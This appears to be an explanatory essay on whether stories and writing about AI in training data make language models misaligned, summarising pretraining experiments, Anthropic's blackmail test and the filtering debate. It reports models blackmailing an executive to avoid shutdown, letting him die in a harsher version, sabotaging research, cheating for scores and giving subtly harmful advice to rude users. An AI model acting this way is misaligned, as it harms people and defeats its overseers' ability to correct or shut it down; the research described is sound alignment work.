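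It is hard to say how much fiction the models are trained on. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) claims that analyses of open models such as Meta's Llama reveal a "massive preponderance" of fiction. That can be true only of the books in the data, since books of all kinds made up less than 5% of the training mixture for the first Llama. Most of the rest was web pages, though these also contain fan fiction, plot summaries and arguments about Skynet.

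### The Alignment Pretraining experiment

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, January 2026) reported the first controlled test of how writing about AI affects language models trained on it. It compared four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and was trained on roughly 550 billion tokens of text.

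1. The first model read ordinary web text.
2. The second read the same text without most of the discussion of AI. A list of blocked terms removed general writing about AI and passages that mention intelligent non-humans, such as HAL 9000, in a negative way. The list caught 9.3% of the main training data, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other text.
3. The third read ordinary web text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs behave badly.
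4. The fourth read ordinary web text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, is the one instrumental convergence would favour. In one question, taken from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

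The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether a model has learned anything more general. The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The post-trained models had also been told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

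| What the model read | Before post-training, matching questions | Before post-training, new questions | After post-training, matching questions | After post-training, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Web text with AI filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

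Documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect. They reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, worked almost as well on new questions, and still made a large difference after post-training. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but much less.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned answers by only six percentage points on the matching questions and had almost no effect on the new ones. After post-training, the model trained on them gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

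#### When the model reads it

The timing of the documents mattered more than their number. In another version, the researchers trained the model on its ordinary text first, then on a billion more tokens, half of them about badly behaved AIs. This model was trained on about a tenth as much of this material as the third model in the table, yet its rate of misaligned answers on the matching questions rose to 74%. Post-training reduced this to 43%, still higher than the 34% for a model without the extra documents.

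Text about well-behaved AIs had a similar effect when it came at the end of pretraining, lowering the rate to about 1% before post-training and 9% afterwards. A company could therefore use this method on an existing model without paying to train a new one from scratch.

#### What do the percentages mean?

A model answering at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is close to guessing and does not show that it has bad intentions almost half the time. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Tice and colleagues presented every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would also score 50%. Some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models may come from this tendency rather than from the text about AI in their training data.

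Guessing can't explain a rate of 9% or 74%, so the artificial documents clearly changed the models' answers. But choosing an answer is much easier than carrying out a plan, and these models were too weak to test in realistic tasks. Each version also came from a single training run, which cost roughly $35,000, and the post-training was simpler than large companies use.

#### Was it the fiction?

Tice and colleagues did not train a model on hostile science fiction alone, so their experiment doesn't show that such fiction makes models worse. The filter removed technical papers and news about AI as well as stories. The artificial documents included research papers, news reports, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science-fiction passages and film summaries.

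The researchers separately tested stories about good characters. One set had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents about specific temptations. The second set did help when the researchers told the model that it was the being in the stories, which suggests that the model had learned about the character but did not treat it as the same sort of thing as an AI assistant.

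One explanation is that most of the text in a novel, such as a chapter about a raft on the Mississippi, has little to do with how an AI should act when somebody wants to shut it down. The more direct documents also resembled the test, and a small model may be unable to apply the example of a loyal friend to a question about secretly copying itself. By the same reasoning, a long novel with a hostile machine in it might influence a model less than a short article about that machine.

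### Claude and the blackmail emails

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a scenario that resembled a thriller. An AI with access to a fictional company's emails learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, the lowest rate. In a harsher version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models took actions that would let the executive die.

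A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the blackmail. They considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, without email or other tools. They think that when the model had to act on its own, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would.

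One of their tests, a related scenario about sabotaging research, supports this. Claude misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, and using a different name weakened that link.

Kutasov and colleagues add that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without science fiction. Misbehaviour fell when they trained a model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This does not show that science fiction caused the misbehaviour, because the new stories could also reduce misbehaviour that had another cause.

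Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes a social media post in which Anthropic says "we believe" the source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil, which could include news and forum arguments as well as novels. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) leaves out the uncertainty and mentions only stories.

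Instrumental convergence is another possible explanation. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, the model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests and that it must prevent its shutdown because it could not serve them afterward. A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article argues that machines behave badly in both stories and reality because it makes sense given their goals. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model could have learned this reasoning from stories or arrived at it independently, and removing the stories would help only if the model had learned it from them.

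#### What stopped it

Anthropic reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment by training it on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though none was about blackmail and many were about difficult conversations. In the stories, the narrator describes how the AI thinks through a problem, sets boundaries or stays calm. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether these descriptions mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

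Fiction had a better effect here than in the study by Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used more capable models and stories closer to the behaviour it wanted, and either difference might explain the better result. The improvement lasted through further training with rewards, although that training was also meant to make the model less harmful.

Kutasov and colleagues also found a more efficient remedy than fiction. They trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test as about 28 times as much text modelled on the test itself. Anthropic's shorter public account, *Teaching Claude why*, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. These models received many kinds of improved training, so the stories can't be credited with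 the whole change.

### Which characters does a model copy?

Stories can influence a model even when they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and on Kimi-K2.6. In one, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

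They then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine and home safety. It never gave harmful advice when the user was polite, but it gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user insulted it, compared with about 1% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. In one conversation, a user sent a rude message about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, and a model trained this way suggested bypassing the breaker.

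Kimi-K2.6 can pick up an attitude from stories even if no character states it. In another set of stories, helpers give good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggests they dislike the work. When researchers then offered the model a choice of tasks, it chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

A model copies characters more when they resemble the role it is playing, which the researchers call the *affinity effect*. They wrote stories in which, when told not to do something, helpful people start talking about bees and dismissive people start talking about crows. The model trained on these stories mostly talked about bees. When the researchers instructed a model to be unhelpful, the dismissive characters influenced it more.

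If the same is true of AI characters, the most frightening machines in fiction may not be the most harmful for a model to train on. AM, which tortures its prisoners and rants about its hatred, has little in common with a polite assistant. HAL is courteous, competent and eager to help until the crew plan to disconnect it, and the humanoids exist to serve. Nobody has tested this. The experiments also involved concentrated extra training, whereas HAL normally appears among billions of other pages in a model's training data.

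The affinity effect also makes filtering harder. A company could remove every story about a treacherous robot and still leave in the stories about treacherous butlers, secretaries and advisers, some of whom may resemble an AI assistant more closely than the Terminator does.

### Filtering, labels and kinder stories

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering the training data helped less than adding good examples, although filtering would be the most direct remedy if hostile stories do harm. Doing both was only slightly better than adding good examples alone. After post-training, 7% of answers to the matching questions were misaligned with both measures, compared with 9% with good examples alone.

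Filtering also has drawbacks. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed almost a tenth of the data, much of it harmless. On a personality test, their filtered model scored higher than the ordinary one for traits such as manipulativeness, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and its answers were closer to guesses. A model trained without text about deceptive AI might also be worse at recognising it, which would be a problem for a company that wants AIs to help catch other AIs. The science-fiction writer on Transformer points out that a capable model could probably work out how to behave badly from a description of good behaviour.

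Alek Westover of Redwood Research makes a better case that companies should filter out a narrower kind of text, namely discussions of the security measures they use against their own models. A model trying to get around these measures would then have to work out how by itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. This argument applies much more to technical reports than to novels.

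Transformer also describes a compromise in which a company keeps the stories but labels some accounts of AI behaviour as bad examples and trains the model not to follow them. A filter has to catch roughly 90% of the harmful text to work, according to Transformer, whereas a model might learn to recognise bad examples that nobody had labelled. The model would still know the stories, but the method depends on the model applying the labels as its makers intend.

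The third remedy is to write more stories about good AIs. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* mentions a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about 5,000 novels in which AI goes well. That is about a dollar per novel, so he presumably did not plan to hire novelists. Tice and colleagues used stories from Silverbook's team in some of their experiments.

One worry about this remedy is that it trains a model on flattering but false claims, since real AIs do not always behave well. A reply in the same discussion is that if the method works, the model will behave as the documents describe, which makes them accurate. But if it works only partly, the model may have a false picture of itself. Kutasov and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a model that gave different answers about what Claude believes and what it believes itself.

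In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories and similar documents to the training data lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points. A more serious risk is that the added documents could make misalignment harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this happens when a model is trained on scenarios close to a safety test, because its score improves but its behaviour elsewhere does not improve much. Stories about unrelated situations are less likely to have this effect, so they may be worth including even if they produce a smaller improvement.

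The benefits may also fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test on animal welfare, while a model trained on questions and answers scored 40%. After another 5,000 examples of ordinary training unrelated to animals, the advantage disappeared. Tice and colleagues used millions of documents, and Anthropic's later training reinforced the same values, which may be why their improvements lasted. Tice and colleagues also found that their method did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

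### Should writers stop warning?

Some readers of *AI 2027* told AI Futures Project not to publish such scenarios, in case they caused the disaster they described. The group replied with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which argues that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does. It cites Claude, which does not behave like the Terminator and shows an interest in altruism and animal welfare that is common at Anthropic but rare among fictional robots. AI Futures Project expects companies to spend a growing share of their effort on post-training, which would further weaken the influence of stories.

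In one experiment, Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to get a high score. The model began to cheat more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

The later evidence supports this argument only in part. Post-training largely corrected the model that was trained on text about badly behaved AIs from the start, but not the model that was trained on it just before post-training. Kutasov and colleagues give an explanation for the blackmail that is close to one a reader suggested under the AI Futures post, that a model falls back on characters from its pretraining data when it faces a situation its post-training did not cover. A superintelligence would presumably face many such situations.

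The project's second argument, that one more story makes little difference, has held up better. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about badly behaved AIs, equivalent to roughly 42,000 novels of 100,000 words, and misaligned answers rose by six points. The effect of a single novel would be far too small to measure. Much smaller amounts of text did have large effects when researchers put them at the end of training or used them as extra training material, but the company building the model, not the novelist, decides what text to use in those ways.

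A text about a named model could have more influence, because a later version might take it as a description of itself. The project partly concedes this exception. The transcripts that affected Claude 4 were of this kind. Researchers who publish such material therefore have more reason to be careful than someone writing about an imaginary computer, and they could ask companies to leave it out of training data.

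Amodei's essay is a long warning about AI, so he evidently doesn't think that people should stop giving such warnings, though his position is sometimes presented as a request for silence. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* criticises him for worrying more about "hyperstition", the idea that a belief can make itself true, than about older arguments for AI risk. It quotes him as calling doomerism "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In his essay, those words describe the belief that doom is inevitable, which could fulfil itself simply because people give up.

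Asking writers to stop could also keep people from hearing warnings they need, if those warnings are right. A company can instead remove a text from its training data and leave it in bookshops. If a model's safety depends on what novelists choose to write, the company has not yet made it safe. The AI Futures Project compares relying on writers' silence to being locked in a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything ever written, and begging people not to mention Death Valley.
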